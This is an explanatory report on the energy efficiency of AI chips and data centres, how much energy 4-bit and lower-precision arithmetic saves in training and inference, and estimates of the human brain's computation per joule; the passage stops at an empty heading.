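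The rack is also the best evidence of how much power a single MI455X uses. Its power budget is about 3,400 watts per GPU, including the rack's other components. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* estimates that each GPU uses more than 2 kilowatts, reasoning that most of the rack's power must go to the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported a projection of about 1.7 kilowatts. At 1,700 watts, the chip would reach 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J in MXFP4. At 2,000 watts, it would reach 2.0 × 10^13, the figure in the first table, and at higher power it would be less efficient.

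### Whole buildings

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre built from Rubin racks. It would hold 40,000 GPUs and reach 1.4 zettaFLOPS (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s) in dense 4-bit arithmetic, or 2 zettaFLOPS on the sparse rating. At 100 megawatts, that is 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J dense and 2 × 10^13 sparse.

This figure looks too good because it makes the building more efficient than a single rack, even though the building must also power cooling and the connections between racks. The design allows 2,500 watts per GPU for everything, while the rack alone needs 3,150 watts per GPU at its highest setting. Forty thousand GPUs fill about 556 racks, which at 227 kilowatts each would draw 126 megawatts before any cooling.

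The explanation is MaxLPS, which NVIDIA says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same site power. An ordinary data centre reserves enough power for every rack to run at full load at once, which rarely happens. MaxLPS combines warmer cooling water with software that moves unused power to the racks that need it. This is sensible, and chips held below their maximum power usually do more work per joule. But the ratio of 1.4 × 10^13 is calculated by dividing the combined peak speed of all the GPUs by a power supply that couldn't run them all at that peak.

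Taking the 40% back out roughly corrects for this and leaves about 28,600 GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 3,500 watts each, which gives 1.0 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Supermicro's plan allots even more power per GPU. Its package, which covers storage and networking as well as computing, has 1,152 GPUs for every 5 megawatts, or about 4,300 watts each.

| System | Power | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | 4-bit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
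| Rubin NVL72 rack | 227 kW | 1.3 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| AMD Helios rack | 245 kW | 1.5 × 10^12 | 5.9 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| NVIDIA building, 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 100 MW | 1.6 × 10^12 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Same building without MaxLPS, about 28,600 GPUs | 100 MW | 1.1 × 10^12 | 5.0 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| Supermicro unit, 1,152 Rubin GPUs | 5 MW | 9.2 × 10^11 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 8.1 × 10^12 |

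Climate also affects these numbers. NVIDIA's design cools the racks with water at 45°C, warm enough that outside air can often carry the heat away without chillers. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. So the same racks would have a lower FLOP/J in Arizona when the whole building's power is counted.

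### What "twice the performance per watt" means without the watts

In April 2026 Google announced two new versions of its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the 8t for training models and the 8i for running them. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists their peak 4-bit speeds as 12.6 and 10.1 petaFLOPS respectively. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood, as does Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Neither article gives a wattage for any of the three chips.

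Without a power figure, the claim isn't enough to place a TPU in the table. If the TPU 8t drew 1,000 watts, it would get 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J in FP4, about the same as Maia 200. It would need to draw about 650 watts to match Rubin at 1,800 watts.

The doubling may not reflect any reduction in the energy used for a given operation. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the 8t introduces native FP4, which doubles the throughput of its matrix units. If Google compared the new chip's peak speed in FP4 with the old one's in FP8, the format alone could account for the factor of two. If it measured real models running on both chips, the claim would mean much more. Google doesn't say which it did, and "up to" makes two the best case either way.

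Vahdat says that a full 8t pod of 9,600 chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. If the per-watt claim refers to the same kind of performance, the new pod must draw at least about one and a half times as much power as the old one.

AMD lists the MI455X's speed in a dozen formats but gives no power figure, although it published one for the MI355X. Its white paper on the MI455X's design lists improved energy efficiency among seven key advances without quantifying it. The table also omits Amazon's Trainium 3. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 has three times Trainium 3's FP4 performance, which implies a little over 3 petaFLOPS for Amazon's chip but gives no power figure.

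NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces) per megawatt for a Rubin rack as for a Blackwell one. Per watt of chip power, Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is only 2.3 times Blackwell's. Both figures can be right, because NVIDIA bases the tenfold figure on one language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and on how fast each user receives text, so it also reflects memory, links between chips and software. A similar claim for NVIDIA's eight-GPU server is harder to defend, because its footnote describes a projection in which the Rubin machine uses sparse NVFP4 and the Blackwell machine uses dense NVFP4.

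### A specification that changed within months

NVIDIA has lowered some bandwidth figures for its Rubin GPU since publishing a preliminary datasheet in June. The datasheet listed 22 terabytes per second between each GPU and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor. NVIDIA's product page now lists 19.2, about 13% less. The figure for links between GPUs also fell, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second.

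The arithmetic ratings stayed the same in every format, so the peak ratios above don't change. The lower memory bandwidth does make it harder to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data. When bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin went from about 0.63 bytes per thousand dense 4-bit operations at peak to 0.55, or from slightly above the MI455X's 0.58 to slightly below it. This could lower the efficiency that a model gets in practice, but it doesn't affect peak FLOP/J.

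## How much energy does lower precision save, and how few bits can a model use?

Cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 ideally shrinks the circuit that multiplies them about sixteenfold, but the adders and wires around it shrink only fourfold. Real chips perform four to nine times as many dense operations per joule in 4-bit formats as in 16-bit ones. Large language models can now train mostly in 4 bits and lose about 1% in quality by the usual measure. Going from 4 bits to 1 would probably improve energy efficiency by less than another factor of two, because a model needs more parameters to make up for coarser ones.

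### Why fewer bits cost less energy

A chip multiplies binary numbers by long multiplication. To multiply 13 by 11, or 1101 by 1011 in binary, it makes one row for each digit of the second number, starting from the right. The row is a copy of 1101 if the digit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and each row is shifted one place further left than the last. The rows here are 13, 26, 0 and 104, which add up to 143.

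A multiplier has to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so an n-bit multiplier needs about n² one-bit cells. Ho and colleagues count 16 AND gates in a 4-bit integer multiplier, which form the rows of partial products, and 12 small adders, which sum them. These use 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can usually merge some of the parts. Scaling the rounded figure by the square of the bit length gives about 4,800 transistors for 16 bits.

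Adding takes less energy than multiplying. An adder for n-bit numbers works column by column and carries, as people do on paper, so it needs about n cells. Moving a number also takes energy in proportion to n, since each bit has to charge or discharge a wire.

| Part of the work | 16-bit | 4-bit | Ideal saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier cells | 256 | 16 | 16-fold |
| Adder cells | 16 | 4 | 4-fold |
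| Bits moved per number | 16 | 4 | 4-fold |

The saving on a whole operation depends on how the energy divides among these parts. If multiplying took all of it, 4-bit arithmetic would be 16 times as efficient as 16-bit arithmetic. If multiplying took half, the saving would be 1 ÷ (0.5/16 + 0.5/4), or 6.4-fold, and if it took a tenth, 4.3-fold. Sending data through wires can easily take most of the energy. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending one 16-bit number across a chip takes about 64 times as much energy as one FP16 operation, which is why designers reuse inputs and keep them close to the multipliers.

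Floating point changes the count a little because the chip multiplies only the mantissas, including the leading 1 that it doesn't store, and adds the exponents.

| Format | Digits multiplied | Multiplier cells | Bits moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 32 |
| TF32 | 11 | 121 | 32 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 16 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 4, plus a share of the scale |

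The number of multiplier cells still falls 16-fold from BF16 to FP4, and 30-fold from FP16 to FP4. The TF32 and FP16 rows help check the theory, because both formats multiply 11-digit numbers, yet NVIDIA rates FP16 at twice the speed of TF32 on both the H100 and Rubin. The most likely reason is that TF32 inputs still travel as 32-bit numbers, so the chip can deliver them to its multipliers only half as fast.

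Part of the circuit hardly shrinks when the inputs have fewer bits. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes how a Blackwell matrix unit sums the 4-bit products in a block, multiplies the sum by the block's scales and adds it to a running total at higher precision. The last two steps use about the same energy however many bits the inputs have.

Control logic adds a much larger overhead. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of FP16 operations it completes per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of those transistors serve FP16, each operation uses about ten times the 4,800 that a bare multiplier needs.

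### What real chips gain

The next table shows each chip's dense peak speed in one format divided by its speed in another. A datasheet gives one rated power for all formats, so these speed ratios are also ratios of peak FLOP/J. Actual power draw may differ somewhat between formats, but manufacturers don't publish those figures.

| Chip | 16-bit to FP8 | FP8 to 4-bit | 16-bit to 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
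| NVIDIA H100 | 2 | no 4-bit rating | no 4-bit rating |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.4 | 2 | 8.8 |
| AMD MI355X | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AMD MI455X | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Microsoft gave no BF16 speed when it announced Maia 200, but the chip also gains about eightfold from BF16 to FP4. No chip reaches the ideal sixteenfold gain, and the older ones gain exactly as much as they would if energy were proportional to the number of bits.

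These ratios depend on how much silicon the designer gave each format as well as on the circuits themselves. The clearest example is Rubin, which NVIDIA rates at 17,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 but only 250 trillion in INT8, the 8-bit integer format. FP8 is 70 times as fast even though both formats use 8 bits. An INT8 multiplier needs 64 cells and an FP8 multiplier needs 16, but that explains at most a factor of four. NVIDIA cut INT8 speed to about an eighth of the H100's 1,980 trillion operations per second while making nearly everything else faster.

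Rubin is also no faster in FP6, a 6-bit format, than in FP8, presumably because the chip runs FP6 through its FP8 units. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as in FP8 because NVIDIA sped up only the 4-bit arithmetic.

The same caution applies to older chips. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, compared the speed of accelerators in several formats with their speed in FP32. On average they were about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. The H100 was 7 times as fast in TF32, 15 times in FP16 and 30 times in INT8. Epoch AI attributes part of the speedup to other changes that arrived with the shorter formats, such as instructions that start a whole matrix multiplication at once and matrix units that need fewer data buffers. FP32 also runs mostly on the ordinary units, so the comparison exaggerates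 the gain from shorter formats.

### How much of the recent progress came from formats?

Rubin at 4 bits gets about 14 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at FP16. Most of that gain comes from the change of format. With both chips at FP16, the gain over four years is only 1.6-fold, because Rubin is four times as fast but uses 2.6 times as much power.

FP16 comparisons are skewed, though, because NVIDIA has been shifting chip area away from that format. The gain in FP8 is about twice as large.

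| Comparison | H100, FLOP/J | Rubin at 1,800 W, FLOP/J | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both chips | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.6-fold |
| FP8 on both chips | 2.8 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 3.4-fold |
| FP8, then 4-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 6.9-fold |
| FP16, then 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 14-fold |

With FP16 as the reference, the 14-fold gain splits into a factor of 1.6 from the chip and 8.8 from the format. With FP8 as the reference, the total gain is 6.9-fold, which splits into 3.4 from the chip and 2 from the format. A developer who trained in BF16 on the H100, as Meta did with its Llama 3 models, could in principle get the whole 14-fold gain. One who had already switched to FP8 could get about half that.

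The export-control score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers, which helps compare chips across formats. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either FP16 or FP8. Rubin scores 64,000 in FP16 and 140,000 in both FP8 and 4-bit. The best score per watt rose 3.4-fold from the H100 to Rubin, which is probably the fairest single measure of progress that doesn't come from using shorter numbers. Per-watt gains shrink by about a fifth if Rubin really draws 2,300 watts.

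Over a longer period, the gain at a fixed format looks stronger, at least for speed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that FP16 speed rose 36% a year, and that number formats and matrix units added to that. At that pace, the 13-fold average advantage of INT8 over FP32 equals about eight and a half years of progress. But designers can get this gain only once, and although transistors may keep improving, a 4-bit number can lose at most three more bits.

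### Training in four bits

Saving energy with lower precision is useful only if the model still works. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. Researchers usually report the harm from low precision as the percentage increase in loss over the same model trained in BF16 or FP8.

In 2024 the outlook for 4 bits was poor. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, with different parts of the model at different precisions. They found that a model with N parameters stored in P bits behaves like a smaller model at full precision, with this effective number of parameters:

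N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

γ is a constant fitted to the data that measures how sensitive the model is to reduced precision. The bracket is cubed because the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and the attention computation each lose precision. As P grows, the bracket approaches 1 and extra bits stop mattering, but when P is small the model loses capacity fast.

Kumar and colleagues then assumed that compute is proportional to the precision P and found that 7 to 8 bits reaches a given loss with the least compute. Below 4 bits, the model would have to be more than four times as large to compensate. Tests on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters agreed with these results.

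The study fitted the law only to integer formats, rounded numbers only in the forward pass, and measured the loss without testing any skills. Later researchers also had better methods. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *1-Bit Wonder* that studies reporting severe damage often left out block scales, which NVFP4 and MXFP4 provide.

A year later NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, about 400 times the data of the largest of those 2024 runs. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 twin for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. In mathematics it was slightly ahead (86.9 against 86.2), and in coding it was behind (56.7 against 59.5), which NVIDIA suspects is noise. Simply rounding everything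 to 4 bits would have failed, so the recipe includes several safeguards:

- Stochastic rounding for gradients, the numbers that tell the training program how to adjust each weight. A value a quarter of the way from 2 to 3 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out.
- A random Hadamard transform, which mixes each group of 16 numbers so that one very large value spreads over the group. Without it, the large value would set the scale and push its neighbours to zero. Applying the same transform to both inputs makes it cancel in the dot product.
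- Higher precision for about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers. With every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss shot up instead of falling.

That experiment was about accuracy. NVIDIA imitated 4-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers in software, so it couldn't show any saving in energy. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company's next report, used the chips' real 4-bit units, and a model with 8 billion active parameters closely matched BF16 accuracy over a trillion tokens. ("Active" parameters are those that a mixture-of-experts model uses for any one token, out of a larger total.)

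Two much larger models followed in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes one with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, which NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training was stable, but some very small gradients rounded to zero. By the end, 7% of all parameters had zero gradients. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 at the same stage, and the number returned to normal after training switched back to BF16.

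The largest of these 4-bit models is the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 and trained it on 74 billion more, instead of training a full BF16 version for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This test is less strict than the earlier one because each BF16 copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, though NVIDIA had previously found that switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost accuracy. The smallest gap, 0.03% from the 16-trillion copy, deserves little weight because training became unstable in both formats around then, and the losses converged as it did.

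The most careful comparison is in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, for which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) also trained full BF16 versions of their models on a trillion tokens. Their best recipe brought the gap to BF16 below 1.2% for a dense 8-billion-parameter model, and below 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, whose repeated runs differed by about 0.06% or less. Most differences in test scores between the two recipes were within noise.

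Two of the study's findings are reasons to be cautious about small studies. With all layers in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of recipes also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%, but it trained models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

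| Source | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Loss above the higher-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then about 1.5%, against FP8 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, against copies switched to BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2%, against BF16 |
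| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | under 0.81%, against BF16 |

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that, in low precision, extra training data eventually makes a model worse. Larger models and smaller blocks delay that point. Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens without instability, so models of that size may not reach it with the amounts of data used today.

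The layers that stay in high precision are necessary for stable training, but they also take a large share of the energy. Suppose that 15% of the arithmetic runs in BF16 and the rest in NVFP4 on Rubin, where a 4-bit operation costs 1/8.75 as much. The average cost per operation is then:

0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 8.75 = 0.25 of the BF16 cost

That is a fourfold saving, less than half of the 8.75-fold on the datasheet, and it lowers Rubin's peak from 1.9 × 10^13 to about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Keeping those layers in FP8 instead would bring the saving back to about 7.6-fold. NVIDIA's recipe allows either format for the last layers, and on Rubin the choice is worth nearly a factor of two. (Nemotron 3 Super keeps its last layers in BF16, along with its attention projections and embeddings.)

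### Running models below four bits

A trained model is easier to shrink than one still in training, because running it doesn't require computing gradients. Four-bit versions are already routine. In its model release *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* (2026), the startup prism-ml compared versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B on 15 benchmarks. The sizes below are the actual average number of bits, which can be well above the advertised number.

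| Version | True bits per weight | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.07 |
| Conventional "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 84.99 |
| Conventional "2-bit" | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.73 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.49 |
| Binary Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.11 |

The 5.2-bit version scores almost as well as the original. At lower precision, conventional compression harms some abilities much more than others. The "2-bit" version scores 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, but only 57.5 on a hard mathematics contest where the original scores 93.3, so a casual user might not notice the damage. The ternary version, whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, does better. It stays within two points of the original in mathematics and three in coding, but loses six to seven points in instruction following, tool use and vision.

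Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage the more data the model was trained on relative to its size, perhaps because each weight then holds more information. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended for getting the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget. Models like this are popular because they are cheap to run, but rounding damages them most.

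*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) covers 29 models with 99 million to 235 billion parameters. Each ternary weight is negative, zero or positive. If the three values were equally likely, a weight would carry log2(3), or about 1.585, bits of information. But zeros make up as much as 51.5% of the weights, so the Intel researchers could store most of the models in less space than the usual packing of five weights to a byte, which takes 1.6 bits per weight. Their scheme uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. Including scales, the models take between about 1.5 and 1.8 bits per weight.

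Shorter weights alone don't make arithmetic use less energy, which limits the gain in FLOP/J. The Intel programs expand the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers before multiplying them, as Apple's Neural Engine does with compressed weights. The programs do move less data from memory, and the best result was 1.27 times as many tokens per second. Kumar and colleagues also find that rounding only the weights in training saves no computation, because the multiplications still run in high precision.

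Maskey and colleagues trained three models on 150 billion tokens each, all with weights that fit in about 7.8 GB. Their experiment shows that models with similar weight memory can differ greatly in the arithmetic they require.

| | 4 billion parameters, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
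| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on all 12 benchmarks, and the 1-bit model was the best on most of them. So when memory is the constraint, many low-bit weights are better than a few precise ones. But the 31-billion-parameter model performs nearly eight times as many multiplications per token as the smallest, and does them in BF16. When a server handles many users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them and spends its time on arithmetic, so the benefit of low-bit weights disappears. Maskey and colleagues saw no speedup from them once the batch size reached 256.

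### How many halvings remain?

A 4-bit format can be halved twice, to 2 bits and then to 1. Under the n² rule, each halving would cut the energy of multiplying fourfold, or 16-fold for both. If all of the chip's energy fell that much, Rubin's efficiency would rise from 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/J to about 3 × 10^14. This is a theoretical upper limit, because an FP4 multiplier has only four cells, so most of the energy must already go to adders, wires and control. If their energy falls in proportion to the number of bits, the two halvings would raise efficiency only fourfold, to about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

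Even fourfold is a generous estimate, because the adders would not shrink that much. The product of two FP4 numbers is a multiple of 0.25 no larger than 36, so the sum of 16 such products needs 13 bits, including the sign. If both inputs were ternary, the sum would need 6 bits. The adders would shrink by a little more than half, which is closer to a twofold saving than a fourfold one. The scales and the running total would still use as much energy as before.

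Accuracy then takes back part of the gain. For weights alone, Maskey and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as Kumar and colleagues, N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/3.32)), with P including the bits for the scales:

| Weight format | Bits with scales | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed to match 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.25 | 72% | 1 |
| 2-bit | 2.25 | 49% | 1.5 times as many |
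| 1-bit | 1.25 | 31% | 2.3 times as many |

A 2-bit model that used half the energy per operation but needed 1.5 times as many operations would save about 25% of the energy. A 1-bit model that used a quarter of the energy per operation but needed 2.3 times as many would save about 40%. Both estimates are optimistic because they leave the activations in BF16, and a chip that multiplied at 1 or 2 bits would need low-precision activations too. *QuEST* (2025) reduced the precision of both weights and activations and kept training stable down to 1 bit, but the best balance of accuracy and resource use was at about 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3.

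Someone who accepts a weaker model, instead of using a larger one to compensate, could keep the whole energy saving. In the Bonsai figures, the loss is 4.6 points with ternary weights and 9 with binary ones. Getting the whole saving would also require a chip with dedicated ternary or binary multipliers, and the leading accelerators of 2026 have no rating below 4 bits.

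## How much computation does the brain do on 20 watts?

Carlsmith's best guess in a 2020 report is that a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s is probably fast enough to do everything a human brain does, if someone can write the software. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, this implies an efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. His plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the FLOP/s estimate, because measurements of the brain's metabolism agree fairly well on the 20 watts.

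### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith tried four methods and put the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. The largest item is usually the synapses:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
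| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

In estimates of the brain's computation, the synapse count and the firing rate each vary by a factor of ten. The FLOPs per synaptic event vary by a factor of a hundred, and no experiment can measure them directly.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 or 100 times a second. Carlsmith's lower rate is based mainly on limits to the brain's energy use. In 2003, Lennie estimated how much energy spikes use and concluded that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can average only about 0.16 spikes per second. Assumptions that minimized the energy per spike raised this to 0.94. An average of 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings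 often show faster firing, but they may be biased towards active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

The low figure of one FLOP per event counts only the addition of the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A spike either happens or doesn't, so multiplying it by the weight means multiplying by 1 or 0, which needs no actual multiplication. Counting the event as a full MAC, as chip makers would, doubles the result. The high figure of 100 allows for details that this count omits. Sarpeshkar (2010), for example, budgets 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

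Both figures count only spikes that arrive, and in that respect they resemble a chip's dense rating. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith treats skipping idle synapses as an engineering problem, since chips can in principle skip them too, but he lists the choice to count only arriving spikes among the main reasons his range could be too low.

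### Neurons, learning and other signals

Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation, and how much depends on the neuron model. This may not be negligible even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, while a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less.

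| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the ion currents that produce a spike. Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary and has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree. Izhikevich's model reproduces most of the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the arithmetic.

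The computation the brain uses for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. In artificial networks, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning roughly doubles the total. Several neuroscientists whom Carlsmith consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, which is within the range already allowed, but others were open to much higher figures.

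The brain has other ways of sending signals, including hormone-like chemicals that drift between cells, direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith doubts that these add much computation, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary spikes. Glia also have little energy to compute with, since a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much as a neuron.

There are good reasons to think the whole range is too high. Groups of thousands of neurons often vary together along only about ten dimensions, so modelling each cell separately may be wasteful. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, noisy parts that grow from a single cell, and chip designers don't face those constraints. Carlsmith finds these arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

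### What detailed neuron models imply

Attempts to predict the behavior of a single neuron suggest a higher number. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's count, the first layer takes 5.7 million MACs per simulated millisecond and the other six take 3.4 million. That comes to roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10^21 for the brain.

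Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed their contribution, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. But the researchers acknowledge that the seven-layer network is an upper bound, because a more thorough search might find a smaller one. The seven-layer network also had to match the timing of every spike, which the brain's tasks may not require.

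The structure of a neuron is another reason to doubt that dendrites add much computation. Suppose a cell adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, which takes 1,010 FLOPs. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total only to 1,120. Dendrites branch like trees, so they can't have more branch points than inputs, which limits how much arithmetic they can add. The argument is weaker for a simulation that updates every branch each millisecond, because updating the branches then takes far more computation than processing the occasional spikes.

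Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, replaced the ordinary units of an image classifier, ResNet-18, with units that had 4, 16 or 64 nonlinear branches, and kept the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic the same. The branched networks learned about as well as the ordinary ones with as few as a quarter of the units, so they passed much less data between layers. The result held when the researchers removed 85% of the connections.

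This suggests that dendrites do more to reduce the brain's wiring than to add computing power, which makes a synapse-based estimate of the brain's computation look more reasonable. The evidence is indirect, though, because the artificial branches were far simpler than real ones and lacked NMDA receptors.

Simulating the brain's biology in more detail takes more computation. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collects estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Some come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, which estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour and 10^25 for a model of their chemistry. These are estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain, and they are a poor guide to how much arithmetic its abilities require.

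### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computation the computer uses to the size of the whole brain. The retina is a natural choice because neuroscientists know its inputs, its outputs and roughly its purpose.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the retina's computation by assuming that it detects edges and motion. He multiplied its million output fibres by 100 calculations per detection and 10 detections a second to get 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy or synapses, so his figure scales to between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina also does things he left out, such as anticipating motion and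 adapting to changes in light.

Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which scales to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The two retina estimates differ by four or five orders of magnitude, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the method is. Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence because nobody has shown that the task requires networks that large.

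For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People recognise around ten images a second, so the classifier would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. The estimate also depends on the share of the visual cortex that does this kind of work and the extra computation needed to make the classifier as good as a person. Carlsmith calls his guesses for both "very made-up". His low, middle and high guesses imply between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. That is close to the mechanistic range, but the guesses are so uncertain that the two estimates were unlikely to disagree.

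### Limits from energy and communication

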